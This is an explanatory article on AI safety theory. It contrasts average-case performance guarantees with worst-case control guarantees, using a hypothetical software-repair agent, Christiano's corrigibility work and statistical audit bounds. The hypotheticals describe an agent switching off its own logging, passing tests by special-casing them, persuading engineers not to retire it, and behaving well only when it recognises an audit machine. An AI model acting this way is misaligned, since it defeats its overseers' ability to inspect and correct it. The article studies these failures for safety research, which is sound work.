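# Guarantees of average performance and guarantees that an AI system stays under control

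## Training, testing and the two guarantees

In AI safety research, a performance guarantee is a claim that an AI system's expected task quality over a stated distribution of inputs meets some minimum level. A control guarantee is a claim that the system never acts to resist oversight or seize resources on any input. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, paired the two in a 2018 post called "Two guarantees" as the minimum that a method for building safe AI should deliver. A system can meet either one and fail the other. Developers usually test a system on problems much like its training problems, and the scores support claims about average quality fairly directly. Researchers disagree about how those scores could support a claim about every input, including inputs unlike anything in training.

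### Policies, losses and distributions

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to repair software. The agent receives tickets that describe faults, reads the code, runs commands and submits patches. The company logs every command, and its engineers rely on the logs to find out what the agent did and to correct it when it goes wrong. For a small share of tickets, the repair involves the company's configuration system, and the agent receives credentials for that system that would also let it switch off its own logging.

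A policy is a rule that takes what a system observes and returns what it does. For the repair agent, the input x is the ticket together with the code and any credentials that come with it, and the output y is everything the agent does before it closes the ticket. Treating a whole ticket as one input is a simplification, since a real agent chooses each command based on what it has seen so far, but the difference matters little here. Most policies are partly random, so π(x), the policy's response to x, is a probability distribution over outputs, and the same ticket can lead to different patches on different days.

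A loss is a number that measures how bad an output is. It is the opposite of a score, which measures how good the output is. To train a policy, developers run a neural network on many inputs, compute the loss, and adjust the network's parameters in small steps so that the average loss falls. The resulting policy is whatever rule the adjusted parameters compute, not one that a developer wrote.

The training distribution is the probability distribution from which the training inputs are drawn. For the company, it might be last year's tickets, all equally likely to be drawn. These would include many web-page faults, a few faults in the billing code, and an occasional ticket with the configuration credentials attached. The frequency of each kind of ticket matters as well as which kinds appear, because the same improvement lowers a policy's average loss more on common inputs than on rare ones.

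A low training loss is weak evidence that a policy will do well on new inputs, since a large network can memorise its examples. Developers therefore hold some inputs back from training and score the finished policy on them. If these inputs are independent draws from the training distribution, the average score on them estimates the average score on fresh inputs from the same source. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019), a DeepMind article, describes this as the prevailing practice in machine learning and notes that it reveals how a model performs in the average case.

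The inputs a system receives in deployment rarely keep following the training distribution. The company may adopt a new programming language, buy a competitor with strange old code, or change its permission system so that every ticket comes with the configuration credentials. Researchers call any such change a distribution shift. An off-distribution input is one that has no probability under the training distribution, or so little that training and tests almost never contain it. A shift can occur without such inputs. After the permission change, for example, each ticket may look normal, but a combination that was rare has become common.

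### An average over inputs

Write p for the distribution of inputs and f(x, y) for the score of output y on input x, with f bounded between 0 and 1. The expected score of a policy π is

V(π) = E[f(x, y)], with x drawn from p and y from π(x),

and a performance guarantee is the claim that V(π) ≥ b for some stated level b. The inequality has no definite meaning until someone has fixed p, f and b.

An average depends on the distribution p it is taken over. Last year's tickets and next year's tickets will give different averages for the same agent, so a claim that the agent "fixes most tickets" is incomplete unless it specifies a population of tickets. Choosing that population can take work. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) trained models to answer hard questions by way of easier subquestions. They note that the distribution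 has to be broad enough to cover the subquestions too, and they leave it to the system's designer to construct such a distribution.

Another problem is that a performance guarantee covers only what the score f measures, which may not be quite what the company wants. For f, the company might use the share of its automated tests that pass after the patch goes in. This is easy to compute, but a patch can pass the tests by treating them as special cases. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user-reported satisfaction, which is easy to measure and a fair proxy for benefit to society until it is optimised hard. The agent may then keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

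Scoring each ticket separately also misses effects that depend on several tickets at once. For example, two patches can each work alone but conflict once both are in the code. Because V is a weighted sum of separate scores, no choice of f on single tickets can capture the conflict. The company could score a whole week of tickets as one input, but it would then have far fewer inputs to test on, and each would be much harder for a person to judge.

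The standard b can be an absolute level, or it can be set relative to another policy ρ, such as a human contractor's. The claim is then V(π) ≥ V(ρ) − ε, where ε is a small allowance. A relative standard is often more informative, because repairing half the tickets may be a poor or an excellent result depending on how hard they are. For a learner that keeps retraining as it works, the corresponding claim is a regret bound, an upper limit on its total shortfall against ρ over time.

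Because f is bounded, rare inputs have little effect on the average score. If two policies behave identically except on a set of inputs with total probability q under p, their expected scores differ by at most q, since no score can change by more than 1. This is why a modest sample is enough to estimate the average. If f could take enormous negative values, one input in a billion might determine V, and a test of ordinary size would almost certainly miss that input.

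### A claim about every input

A violation is a single act that breaks the control guarantee, and B(x) is the set of outputs that contain a violation on input x. What belongs in B needs some care, but switching off the logs unasked can serve as an example for now. The control guarantee is that, for every x, the probability that π(x) yields an output in B(x) is zero.

Changing p, the mix of tickets, can change the agent's expected score, but not whether the control guarantee is true. One ticket on which the agent disables its logs is enough to refute the control guarantee, whereas one ticket can refute the claim that V(π) ≥ b only if it makes up a large part of the distribution.

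Control can be included in the performance measure by scoring every violation 0. If V(π) ≥ 1 − δ under that score, the probability of a violation on a random input is at most δ, which limits violations without ruling them out. If each violation instead scores −M, the same inequality gives a tighter limit of δ/(1 + M). But someone still has to establish the inequality, and if violations are too rare to appear in the test, the measured average is the same whether M is ten or ten million. Even a perfect expected score, known for certain, would rule out violations only on inputs that have positive probability under p.

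An AI system can perform well on average and still fail almost certainly on particular inputs, even ones that don't look difficult. Kohli and colleagues describe agents that matched human-level performance on average at finding a goal in three-dimensional mazes. Random sampling almost never produced a maze on which these agents were likely to fail. When the researchers searched for such mazes deliberately, they found some in which the agents failed to reach the goal at all. The failures persisted after the researchers removed many of the walls, which made the mazes simpler than the ones the agents usually solved. This evidence concerns only competence, since getting lost in a maze doesn't violate a guarantee of control.

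Suppose the company can choose between two repair agents. The first is mediocre. It handles simple tickets but fails on many of the others, submitting patches that the engineers have to redo. When a ticket comes with the configuration credentials, it uses them for the repair if it can work out how, and it would never touch the logging on any ticket the company could give it. The second agent repairs nearly everything quickly and well. But on some of the tickets that give it access to the logging, it switches the logging off, perhaps because the tests run faster that way, and leaves it off after finishing an excellent patch.

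The mediocre agent satisfies the control guarantee but fails any ambitious performance guarantee, while the excellent agent does the reverse. If f is the share of tests that pass, the excellent agent ranks first on held-out score, since its violations don't lower that score and may even raise it. It probably still ranks first if the company amends f to penalize violations, because so few tickets come with credentials.

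An agent that occasionally disables the log is harder to accept than one that occasionally writes a bad patch, because a bad patch can still be corrected. The tests fail or a customer complains, and an engineer reads the log and fixes the fault. An agent that disables the log has removed part of what the engineers would use to notice the error, and whatever it does next goes unrecorded. This is why the company would want a claim about every input here, although nobody asks for one about patches.

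The control guarantee alone is cheap, on the other hand. An agent that closes every ticket without doing anything satisfies it perfectly.

### Where the pair comes from

Shah (2018), in the weekly digest *Alignment Newsletter*, summarised Christiano's April 2018 post as proposing that alignment research should aim to produce, at a minimum, an AI with good behaviour in the average case and reasonable behaviour in the worst case. The two adjectives differ because the control guarantee covers far more inputs than the performance guarantee but requires much less on each, only that the system avoid one class of acts. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable representation of his views, includes both demands in its statement of purpose. The assistants should be competitive with unaligned alternatives, which is a relative performance standard, and they should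 never attempt to kill or manipulate their operators. The FAQ also gives a reason to think the second demand is achievable: human values are intricate and hard to learn, but it takes very little understanding of people to predict that they would object to being killed or manipulated.

The post was part of a larger plan called iterated amplification. A human works with several copies of the current AI agent to answer a question that none of them could answer alone. The human breaks the question into subquestions, gives those to the copies and combines their answers. Together, the human and the copies form an amplified overseer. Developers then distil this overseer by training a single new agent to imitate its answers or to earn its approval. The new agent replaces the old copies, and the cycle starts again.

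Christiano and colleagues tested the scheme on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, with a hand-coded procedure in place of the human. The agents learned almost as fast as agents trained directly on correct answers. They needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split up a question, while direct training needed tens of millions of solved questions. These results are evidence only for the performance guarantee, because the puzzles don't include an overseer that an agent could resist. Christiano and colleagues also observe that the distilled agent will generally not follow the same steps as the overseer it learned from, so matching answers don't show that it uses the same method.

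Each cycle should preserve both guarantees. If the first agent has both, and neither amplification nor distillation loses them, then every later agent has both, however capable it becomes. Distillation is the worrying step. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* considers the objection that imitation produces something "mostly aligned", which might be tolerable once but alarming after a hundred rounds. It answers that imitation is only the start of the new agent's training. The amplified overseer, which is stronger than the agent it trains, also inspects that agent's reasoning at random and penalises anything subversive. Developers add training on scenarios designed to tempt the agent to misbehave.

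That answer makes control of the new agent depend on how well another agent, the overseer, performs. The overseer's task is to search for inputs on which the new agent would misbehave, and Christiano hoped it would need to do this well only on average. The choice of p, the overseer's task distribution, is therefore critical. An overseer could be good at checking agents in general, miss the faults of the one in training, and still have a good average. Christiano proposed putting about half the weight of p on checking the agent currently in training, so that an overseer that failed this check could not have a good average. He acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to pose the check in a form that would work.

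The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano later founded, has since recast the worst-case half as an estimation problem. It plans to build an estimator of how often a model will cause a catastrophe, make the estimator robust to adversaries, and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. This would fall short of the control guarantee, because the estimate depends on a distribution of inputs and an acceptably small rate can still be above zero. But it would go well beyond a held-out test, which provides almost no information about events too rare to appear in it.

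## What counts as staying under control

B(x) is the set of outputs that break the control guarantee on input x. The only example so far is an agent switching off its logs unasked. A usable guarantee needs a rule that determines which other outputs belong in B(x). The rule must forbid enough that an agent can't obey it and still escape its overseers, but not so much that an agent can't obey it and do useful work.

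Christiano turned these worries into two conditions on what he calls acceptable behaviour. The first is that developers can be happy with a model that always behaves acceptably and also earns a high reward on average. The second is that requiring acceptable behaviour every time doesn't make a hard problem much harder. If every output counted as acceptable, the second condition would hold but the first would fail, because an agent could take over the company's servers and still be behaving acceptably. Accepting only flawless patches would satisfy the first condition but not the second, because nobody could train an agent to meet that standard. A definition of "acceptable" has to meet both conditions, and it isn't obvious that any does. Evan Hubinger builds on these conditions in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*.

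Hubinger considers it acceptable for an AI system to make an honest mistake or to fail to do anything interesting. An agent that closes every ticket without working on it therefore passes. This is useful because it shows that at least one policy satisfies the guarantee on every input.

The idle agent isn't corrigible, however, because it doesn't help with anything. A corrigible agent is disposed to let its overseers inspect, correct and shut it down, and to help them do so. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes corrigibility as alignment plus extreme caution about whether the agent is aligned and cautious enough. Such an agent asks its overseers when it is unsure what they would approve of. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai describes corrigibility as roughly being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control. The control guarantee covers only the second of these.

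### Malign and benign failures

Christiano sorts failures by whether the system stays competent. In a benign failure, the system meets a situation it doesn't know how to handle and does badly. It may behave erratically or serve an outside attacker, as when someone tricks the repair agent into posting a password by hiding a line in a ticket. In a malign failure, the system stays competent but pursues a goal its overseers didn't intend.

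Benign failures can still be disastrous. Christiano compares them to security holes and allows that in a high-stakes situation they could threaten everyone, as human incompetence could. But they don't push events in any consistent direction, whereas malign failures systematically favour whatever goals AI systems tend to pursue when they fail. He thinks it is neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case. The control guarantee is about malign failures, which seem to him less likely and perhaps avoidable even in the worst case.

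The line between an ordinary mistake and an act against the overseers isn't always sharp. Suppose the repair agent estimates what the engineers want, then searches all possible plans for the one that scores highest on its estimate. If the estimate slightly undervalues the logs, and switching them off saves a few minutes, the search may well settle on a plan that switches them off. The error in the estimate is an ordinary mistake, but a capable search turns it into a competent act against the overseers. Christiano raised this pattern himself. He hoped that aiming for corrigible rather than optimal behaviour would make the line sharper, and in 2018 he called that hope highly speculative.

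In the comments on *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, he explained that an agent has a reason to learn more about what the engineers want if it treats its estimate as a best guess about that and asks what it should do given the guess, whereas an agent that asks which behaviour is best according to its estimate has no use for a correction to it. He would still want the first agent to notice and reject any plan that includes taking away a person's ability to stop it.

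### Judging outcomes, acts or intentions

Christiano's 2016 post *Learning with catastrophes* describes a judge who reads a transcript of everything an agent observed and did, and decides whether it was catastrophic. The judge should say yes only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible, meaning that people have a right to expect the agent to handle them. A guarantee against catastrophe therefore doesn't have to cover every possible input. But it still has to cover far more than the inputs that are likely in training, because an input can be plausible and still have almost no probability under the training distribution.

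The post assumes that some policy never produces a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. A commenter pointed out that this can't be true if the judge considers only outcomes, because for any terrible observation, some environment produces it regardless of what the agent does. For example, a failing disk can destroy the repair agent's logs while the agent is idle. If lost logs were enough for a violation, even an idle agent would break the guarantee, so the judge has to consider the agent's part in what happened.

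A violation can be defined by the act or by the intent behind it. Under an act definition, an output is a violation if it contains a listed operation, such as stopping the logging process or copying the agent to another machine, whatever the reason. Under an intent definition, an output is a violation if the agent uses its competence to weaken its overseers' ability to inspect, correct or stop it, or to gain resources they haven't granted. The phrase "acts to resist oversight" suggests the intent definition, which also matches the idea of a malign failure.

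The act definition fits the notation better because B(x) is a set of outputs. Two agents can issue identical commands on the same ticket, one through a misunderstanding and the other to avoid a correction. If the definition depends on intent, only the second agent commits a violation, and a rule that distinguishes the two has to apply to both the output and the computation that produced it.

In the comments on *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Dai described an AI whose user tells it to make some money. It hacks the user's bank without being detected, not knowing that the user would object. Christiano called this a failure of competence rather than incorrigibility, and one that a competent agent would probably avoid. The AI would have been incorrigible if it had hidden the hack because it knew people would correct it if they noticed, or if it had scaled back the usual ways of informing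 people. An act definition that listed unauthorised access would count the hack as a violation in all of these cases.

Dai had put the case to a commenter who distinguishes "intent corrigibility" (not optimising for bad outcomes) from "consequence corrigibility" (competently producing outcomes that people would describe as corrigible). The commenter thinks Christiano's plan requires a worst-case guarantee only for intent. Good consequences fall under general competence, where the claim is about average performance, and no reasoner with limited computing power could guarantee them in every case.

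Christiano's treatment of the bank suggests a partial test of intent. If an agent hides something because detection would bring a correction, it should have less reason to hide it when no correction would follow. Testers can vary whether a correction would follow and watch what the agent does. The results cover only the variations they try, though, and an agent that recognises the test may behave differently during it.

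### Where the definitions disagree

Suppose a full disk blocks the repair agent's tests, and the agent clears space by deleting a folder that turns out to hold its logs. A definition based on intent would treat this as a benign failure that doesn't break the guarantee, while a definition based on acts would treat it as a violation if its list includes deleting logs. The company can easily check the act if it keeps a copy of the logs on another machine. Intent is harder to check, since a malign agent would also call the deletion an accident, but engineers can get some evidence by rerunning the ticket with the logs in a small folder elsewhere and seeing whether the agent still tries to delete them. If honest mistakes count as violations, the guarantee requires the agent never to delete logs by accident. That could make a hard problem much harder, which Christiano's second condition on acceptability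 is meant to prevent.

Another ticket needs a database that the agent can't open, so it asks for access and gets it. The guarantee is meant to limit gaining access, but this task requires it. A definition based on acts therefore needs a baseline, such as a rule that the agent holds only permissions that a named person granted for the current ticket, and gives them up when the ticket closes. A script can check this against the permission records, although it will also flag an agent that kept a permission by mistake. A definition based on intent depends on whether the agent wanted the access for this ticket or for some later purpose. The records look the same in both cases until the agent uses the access for something else.

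If the company decides to retire the agent, the agent might object in writing and then stop when told. Under an act definition it has done nothing wrong, and the engineers can easily check that it stopped. Under an intent definition, the verdict depends on why it objected as it did. If it lists the repairs that will go unfinished because it thinks the engineers would want to know, it is informing its overseers. If it picks whatever sentences are most likely to keep it running, it is using its competence to weaken their control, even if every sentence is true. The engineers can check whether the sentences are true much more easily than they can check why the agent chose them. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* acknowledges a related problem that neither definition covers. An assistant might accidentally lead its operator to an extreme conclusion while thinking only in ways the operator approves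 of. The FAQ calls this potentially severe but leaves it outside the plan's aims, on the grounds that a very capable human assistant could do the same.

Cases where the overseer has been deceived are harder to judge. Suppose an attacker forges a report that the agent is leaking data, and an engineer who believes it orders the agent to stop halfway through a repair that would have shut the attacker out. The agent has spotted the forgery and carries on. This is a violation if the agent is judged by its actions, and the order and the agent's next few commands are enough to establish that. It may not be one if the agent is judged by its intent, since it is trying to protect the engineers' control of their own systems. But the engineer can't easily check the agent's claim that she has been fooled, and an agent trying only to keep running would have reason to make the same claim.

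*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) formally defines a goal as corrigible if it creates no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper goal updates, which are changes that people request through designated channels. This definition doesn't depend on what the overseer knows. If the engineer's order to stop came through such a channel, the agent should tell her about the forgery and stop. Orders to act are different, because the agent can do nothing without breaking the guarantee. If the attacker had tricked her into ordering the logs switched off, the agent could decline.

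Harm can also build up without any violation. A thousand patches might each make the code a little harder to read, until the engineers can neither follow what the agent does nor manage without it. Judged by act, no single patch is a violation. The company could put whole sequences of patches into B, but someone would have to decide how much lost readability is too much. Judged by intent, the sequence is a violation only if the agent was working towards that dependence, so two identical histories can get different verdicts. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* considers the objection that subtle mistakes might add up to a catastrophe, and answers that people's own mistakes might also add up to one. The plan aims only for an assistant that doesn't try to lead people into a catastrophe. On that view, slow accidental harm is a matter of average quality over time, which retraining can improve as long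 as people notice the harm.

In most of these cases, engineers could check the act, but they care about the intent. They could connect the two by forbidding so many acts that no agent could resist its overseers without committing one. Christiano suggested something like this when he wrote that a system could keep an extremely wide margin around anything irreversible. The list of forbidden acts would include many harmless ones, such as deleting any file on the same disk as the logs, and the engineers would have to do those themselves. If the list is complete, an agent that never commits a listed act never resists, whatever it intends. But the agent may know ways to resist that the people writing the list don't. *Learning with catastrophes* deals with the same problem by using a team of humans and AI as the judge, one more competent than the system being judged.

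A participant in the discussion under *Paul's research agenda FAQ* doubted that anyone could separate the forbidden behavior from the rest of what an AI does. If people use an AI for something as large as preventing a nuclear war, avoiding catastrophe is part of all its reasoning and not a separate constraint. This is a good objection if a violation is any decision with a terrible result. It is less convincing against a guarantee that an AI won't resist oversight, because an AI can give bad diplomatic advice without resisting oversight.

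### Taylor's formula and her objection

Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher, combined average performance and the avoidance of catastrophes in one formula in the same discussion. In the notation used so far, the combined score of a policy is

W(π) = V(π) − max over all x of c(x, π(x)),

where V(π) is the expected score and c is a bounded catastrophe score, which measures how bad the policy's behaviour is on a single input. The second term is a maximum, so the single worst input determines it, however rare that input is.

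Let c(x, π(x)) be M times the probability that π(x) contains a violation. The maximum is then zero exactly when the control guarantee holds. Let r be the probability that the policy with the highest W commits a violation on its worst input. The idle agent never commits a violation and has an expected score of at least 0, so the best policy must have V(π) − Mr ≥ 0. Since V(π) is at most 1, r is at most 1/M. This limit applies to every input separately, whereas penalising violations inside an average limits only how often they happen overall. But testers can't get the maximum from a sample of inputs, although they can estimate an average from one.

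Taylor objected that a policy can do well on this formula and still fall far short of what people want. Her reason generalises the case of two conflicting patches. V(π) is linear in the policy, so changing what the agent does on one input has the same effect on V(π) whatever the agent does on the others. Real utility often depends on how the outputs combine. If an agent writes a program one character at a time, each character is a separate output, and one wrong character can crash the program. Suppose the agent gets each of 1,000 characters right with probability 0.999, independently of the rest. Its average score per character is 99.9%, but the whole program is free of errors only about 37% of the time (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37).

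She also mentioned copies of an AI that must end up in different places. Say two copies receive the same input, and each has to go left or right. If their shared policy is always to go left, they always collide, but if each copy tosses a coin, they end up apart half the time. Yet no choice of f makes the coin toss score higher than both fixed choices, because the coin toss's score is an average of their scores.

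Scoring whole programs solves the problem with scoring single characters. Taylor expected the problem to recur with whole episodes, because people can judge only fairly short ones, and what they want depends on how the episodes fit together. She granted that the catastrophe term can handle some interactions between episodes. It can't sensibly handle typing errors, though, because no agent that anyone knows how to train would pass if every wrong character were a catastrophe.

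Christiano replied that the easiest way to think about an action's score is as its marginal impact, or how much it changes the result given everything else the system does. For a small change in the policy, adding up marginal impacts gives nearly the right change in utility, much as a straight line follows a curve over a short distance. For larger changes, this approximation can fail. If the system must get three things right to win a prize and currently gets none right, getting one right has no marginal impact, and training can get stuck. He leaves such cases to the overseer, who can base the score on how good the system will be after training instead of how good it is now.

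Christiano meant the catastrophe term to keep the weights of rare decisions from becoming enormous, not to repair the linear approximation. Some decisions carry more weight than others because their marginal impacts differ in size. If a few rare decisions can ruin everything, their weights become so large that a sample of ordinary decisions is a poor guide to the total. Christiano conceded that the term can't prevent this in every case. He was trying to avoid a class of failures, not to reach the best possible policy. He considered some of Taylor's other demands, such as that an AI be predictable, to be separate problems, just as being good at chess is.

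Taylor's objection therefore still counts against the claim that the two guarantees together are enough for good results. It matters more to developers who want results close to the best possible, since an acceptable agent with a high average may fall short of that. Developers who want a useful agent that doesn't turn against them can treat a crashed program as a benign failure and fix it. Christiano added that any decision-maker faces similar difficulties, so the objection matters only if some unaligned AI would handle them better.

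### How hard the property is to add

Christiano asked how much larger a model has to be if it must behave corrigibly on all inputs as well as do its task well. He thought some requirements covering all inputs probably do need a larger model. His example was an image classifier that gets every slightly altered picture right, which probably has to be larger than one that gets most of them right, because it has to match a complicated boundary everywhere. Control looked easier to him, because a model only has to avoid actions that are well optimised to break the training process. He expected a large space of models to have that property, so that training can search among them for a competent one.

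*Paul's research agenda FAQ* also attributes to Christiano the intuitions that corrigibility has a simple core that people should find easy to impart, and that a somewhat corrigible agent will want to become more so. The reasoning for the second is that a very cautious agent wants to know more about how things could go wrong, and what it learns makes it more cautious. Christiano acknowledges that both intuitions could be wrong, which would make him much more pessimistic about the whole plan.

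A critic in the comments on the FAQ thought corrigibility would be about as hard to train as a belief that 51 is prime. Because 51 is 3 × 17, a model that is good at arithmetic will run into that fact in many calculations. To keep the false belief in place, developers would have to isolate it from the rest of the model's knowledge or damage the model's arithmetic. Deference is supposed to be unnatural in the same way, because a capable planner finds in task after task that it can achieve more if nobody interrupts it, and its developers are asking it never to act on that.

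The comparison draws on an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of Christiano's plan. Yudkowsky agrees with Christiano that corrigibility probably has a core simpler than the whole of human values, but he thinks almost any detailed way for a mind to work leads it away from deference. He imagines people raised to have great respect for a bizarre alien that eats babies. However strong that respect, their own ways of thinking wouldn't lead them to defer to the alien as they grew more intelligent and reflected further.

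Being corrigible is only loosely comparable to believing that 51 is prime, because a corrigible agent doesn't have to believe anything false. It can know that its tests would run faster without logging and still leave the logging on. The pressure against corrigibility has to come from the agent's goals. An agent that cares only about closing tickets has a reason to prevent interruptions, but the comparison with arithmetic doesn't show whether training produces such agents.

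The critic also suspected that few kinds of agent would be corrigible, and that many would only seem so until they had a chance to turn on their overseers. Christiano answered that an agent waiting for such a chance was never one of those that become more corrigible on their own. If corrigibility does tend to strengthen itself, it should take a distinct event, rather than a gradual buildup of small errors, to make a corrigible agent treacherous. He left open whether developers could rule out such an event.

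*Corrigibility Transformation* offers a construction meant to make nearly any goal corrigible without sacrificing performance. The agent predicts the reward it would get if it could prevent updates at no cost. That prediction also determines its reward when it accepts updates, so it gains nothing by preventing them. If the construction is sound, an agent can pursue a goal well and still accept correction, which is some evidence against the pessimists. The construction does not show whether ordinary training would produce such a goal, or how large a model would have to be to follow it on every input.

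Experiments had contributed little by late 2025. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes building AI systems whose only goal is corrigibility. In October 2025 he told Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that essentially no empirical work had followed from the proposal, not even a benchmark or a training run. A commenter on *Why corrigibility is hard and important*, a more recent statement of the pessimists' case, complains that pessimists treat every AI that is hard to steer as confirmation of their view, and don't revise it when the difficulty turns out to have a different cause that is easy to fix. That may be a fair complaint about how they argue, but an easy fix for one observed fault is only weak evidence about how a system behaves on all inputs.

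Measuring the extra model size that corrigibility requires, in Christiano's terms, would be difficult even with many experiments. Researchers would have to find the smallest model that does the task and the smallest that does it while also behaving corrigibly on every input. They can recognise the first from its test scores, but to recognise the second they would need a way to tell that a model has no undiscovered violations.

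## What a test on the training distribution can prove

The most direct way for the company to look for undiscovered violations is to audit a random sample of tickets. For each ticket, an engineer reviews everything the agent did and records whether any of it was a violation. Assume for now that the engineers never miss a violation and that they draw the tickets independently from p, the training distribution. The audits are then evidence about a single number, the violation rate θ, which is the probability that the agent commits a violation on a ticket drawn from p.

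### The zero-failure bound

An agent with violation rate θ gets through one audit cleanly with probability 1 − θ, and through n independent audits with probability (1 − θ)^n. The larger θ is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper limit is the value of θ at which a clean record has only a 5% chance:

(1 − θ)^n = 0.05, so θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the agent's true rate were above 3/n, fewer than 5% of sets of n audits would come out clean. This is a weaker claim than saying there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/n, because that probability would also depend on how likely each rate seemed before the audits.

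*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2024) derives a bound of this kind for robots. The bound is analogous to the one-sided Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard interval for an unknown proportion that statisticians can't tighten without adding artificial randomness. It depends only on the number of test runs and the error rate the user will tolerate. The robot's complexity doesn't matter, so a large neural network gets the same bound as a ten-line script with the same clean record.

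With 100,000 clean audits, the company's limit is 0.00003. If the company expects to give the agent ten million tickets, that rate would mean about 300 violations, so the audits don't rule out the agent switching off its logs 300 times. If the company wants the expected number of violations over all ten million tickets to be at most 0.01, the rate has to be at most one in a billion. Showing that takes about three billion clean audits, which is 300 times the number of tickets the agent will ever handle and would take about 95 years at one audit per second.

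Aircraft also need to be more reliable than testing alone can show. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) put the acceptable rate of catastrophic failure for an airliner at about one in a billion flight hours. They reckon that, without other information, n failure-free hours give about a 50% chance that the next n will also be failure-free. Showing the required reliability by testing alone would therefore take about a billion hours, or around 115,000 years. Regulators can certify aircraft anyway because engineers also examine the design and construction, which gives them reason to believe that there are few faults. Given 95% prior confidence that a system has no faults, n failure-free hours justify expecting another 10n. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it infeasible to understand machine learning systems this way, because developers arrive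 at the systems' inner workings by experiment and can't read them.

In practice the limit will often be weaker than 3/n because engineers miss some violations. If they notice each violation with probability s, the chance of a clean record is (1 − sθ)^n and the limit rises to 3/(sn), so engineers who catch half of all violations need twice as many audits to reach the same limit. If the agent can hide some kind of violation completely, the audits give no limit on violations of that kind.

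The company may also audit several versions of the agent and release one that shows no failures. Suppose it has twenty versions, each with a true failure rate just above 3/n, and audits each on its own sample. The chance that at least one shows no failures by luck is about 64%. Vincent and colleagues show that choosing among policies requires a correction for this. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of versions. For twenty versions, this raises the limit from 3/n to about 6/n, a modest increase. But a company that repairs each fault and reruns the same tickets until none fails can't use the formula, because those tickets are no longer an independent sample.

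### When the mix of tickets changes

Suppose the agent switches off its logs whenever it holds the configuration credentials and finds the disk nearly full, and at no other time. In last year's mix of tickets, one in 10,000 comes with the credentials and one in 100 involves a nearly full disk. If these are independent, both occur on one ticket in a million. The chance that 100,000 audits include no such ticket is (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 90%. So the company will probably find no violations, and the limit it calculates will be correct, since one in a million is well below 0.00003. In ten million tickets from the same mix, the agent would commit about ten violations.

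Then the company changes its permission system so that every ticket comes with the credentials. The dangerous combination now occurs whenever the disk is nearly full, which happens in one ticket in 100, so ten million tickets produce about 100,000 violations.

A general bound covers such cases. Let r(x) be the probability that the agent commits a violation on input x, let p′ be the new distribution, and let R be the largest value that the ratio p′(x)/p(x) takes on any input. The new violation rate is

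θ′ = Σ p′(x) r(x) = Σ [p′(x)/p(x)] p(x) r(x) ≤ R θ.

The new rate is at most the old rate times the largest density ratio, R. In the example R is 10,000, because each ticket with credentials has become 10,000 times as common, and the true rate rises by the same factor, from one in a million to one in 100. But the company knows only the upper limit on the old rate, 0.00003, which becomes 0.3 after the change. So even with 100,000 clean audits, it can't rule out three million violations in the next ten million tickets. To lower the limit on the expected number of violations to 0.01 under the new mix, it would need about thirty trillion clean audits from the old one.

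If the new mix includes tickets that the old one excluded, p(x) is zero for those tickets and the ratio has no finite value. The best available bound is then θ′ ≤ Rθ + m, where m is the share of the new mix that the old one excluded and R is the largest ratio on the rest. For example, if a tenth of the company's tickets now involve a newly adopted programming language, the agent could commit a violation on every one of those tickets, whatever the old audits found.

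Vincent and colleagues calculate how much confidence their bounds lose when reality differs from the simulator, and how to widen the bounds so that they still hold for a given amount of difference. The user has to supply that amount. The company could do so for the permission change, which it planned itself, but would struggle to do so for next year's customers. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly argue that tests in general have to be drawn at random from the conditions the system will meet, and that any extrapolation from them assumes the future will be like the past.

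An attacker who writes tickets can put all the probability on a single input. The bound becomes r(x) ≤ θ/p(x), which limits the chance of a violation on that input. For an input that made up one in a million of last year's tickets, 100,000 clean audits give a limit of 0.00003/0.000001 = 30, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. The audits give a limit below 1 only for inputs more common than about three in 100,000, and almost all possible tickets are far rarer. The control guarantee requires r(x) to be zero for every x, including these rare tickets.

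### Two policies that no sample can separate

A more basic limitation is that sampling from p can't distinguish policies that differ only on inputs with zero probability under p, however large the sample is and however the engineers score it. Suppose policies A and B behave identically on every input to which p gives any probability, but on all other inputs A leaves the logs alone and B switches them off. If the engineers draw tickets from p, the two policies produce records with the same distribution. Any rule for accepting or rejecting an agent based on those records therefore accepts A and B equally often, so a rule that nearly always rejects B also nearly always rejects A.

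A version of the argument also holds for inputs that are rare under p but still possible. If A and B differ only on inputs with total probability s, the chance that n draws include one of them is at most ns, so under any rule, the probabilities of accepting A and B differ by at most ns. Inputs that combine credentials and a full disk have a probability of one in a million, so with 100,000 audits the two probabilities differ by at most 10 percentage points.

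Inputs that p excludes can be ordinary. Every live ticket, for example, has a later date than any training ticket. An audit may also run on a machine with a recognisable name. If so, the audit distribution excludes live tickets, even if the engineers copied the text of each ticket exactly. A policy that checks the machine's name could then behave like A during every audit and like B on live tickets.

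None of this makes B likely. Many policies fit the same training data equally well, and which one training produces depends on the network and on how its parameters are adjusted. In many cases B may need extra machinery to recognise unfamiliar inputs, which would make it less likely if training tends to find simpler policies. In other cases the safe policy could be the one that needs something extra. Suppose the agent has learned to do whatever makes the tests run fast, and on training tickets this never involved the logs. Leaving the logs on when switching them off would speed up the tests then takes an additional rule, which nothing in training rewarded. Either way, the belief that the agent is A and not B is a generalisation claim. A and B have the same test record, so the evidence for that claim must come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of how training works or what goes on inside the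 network.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

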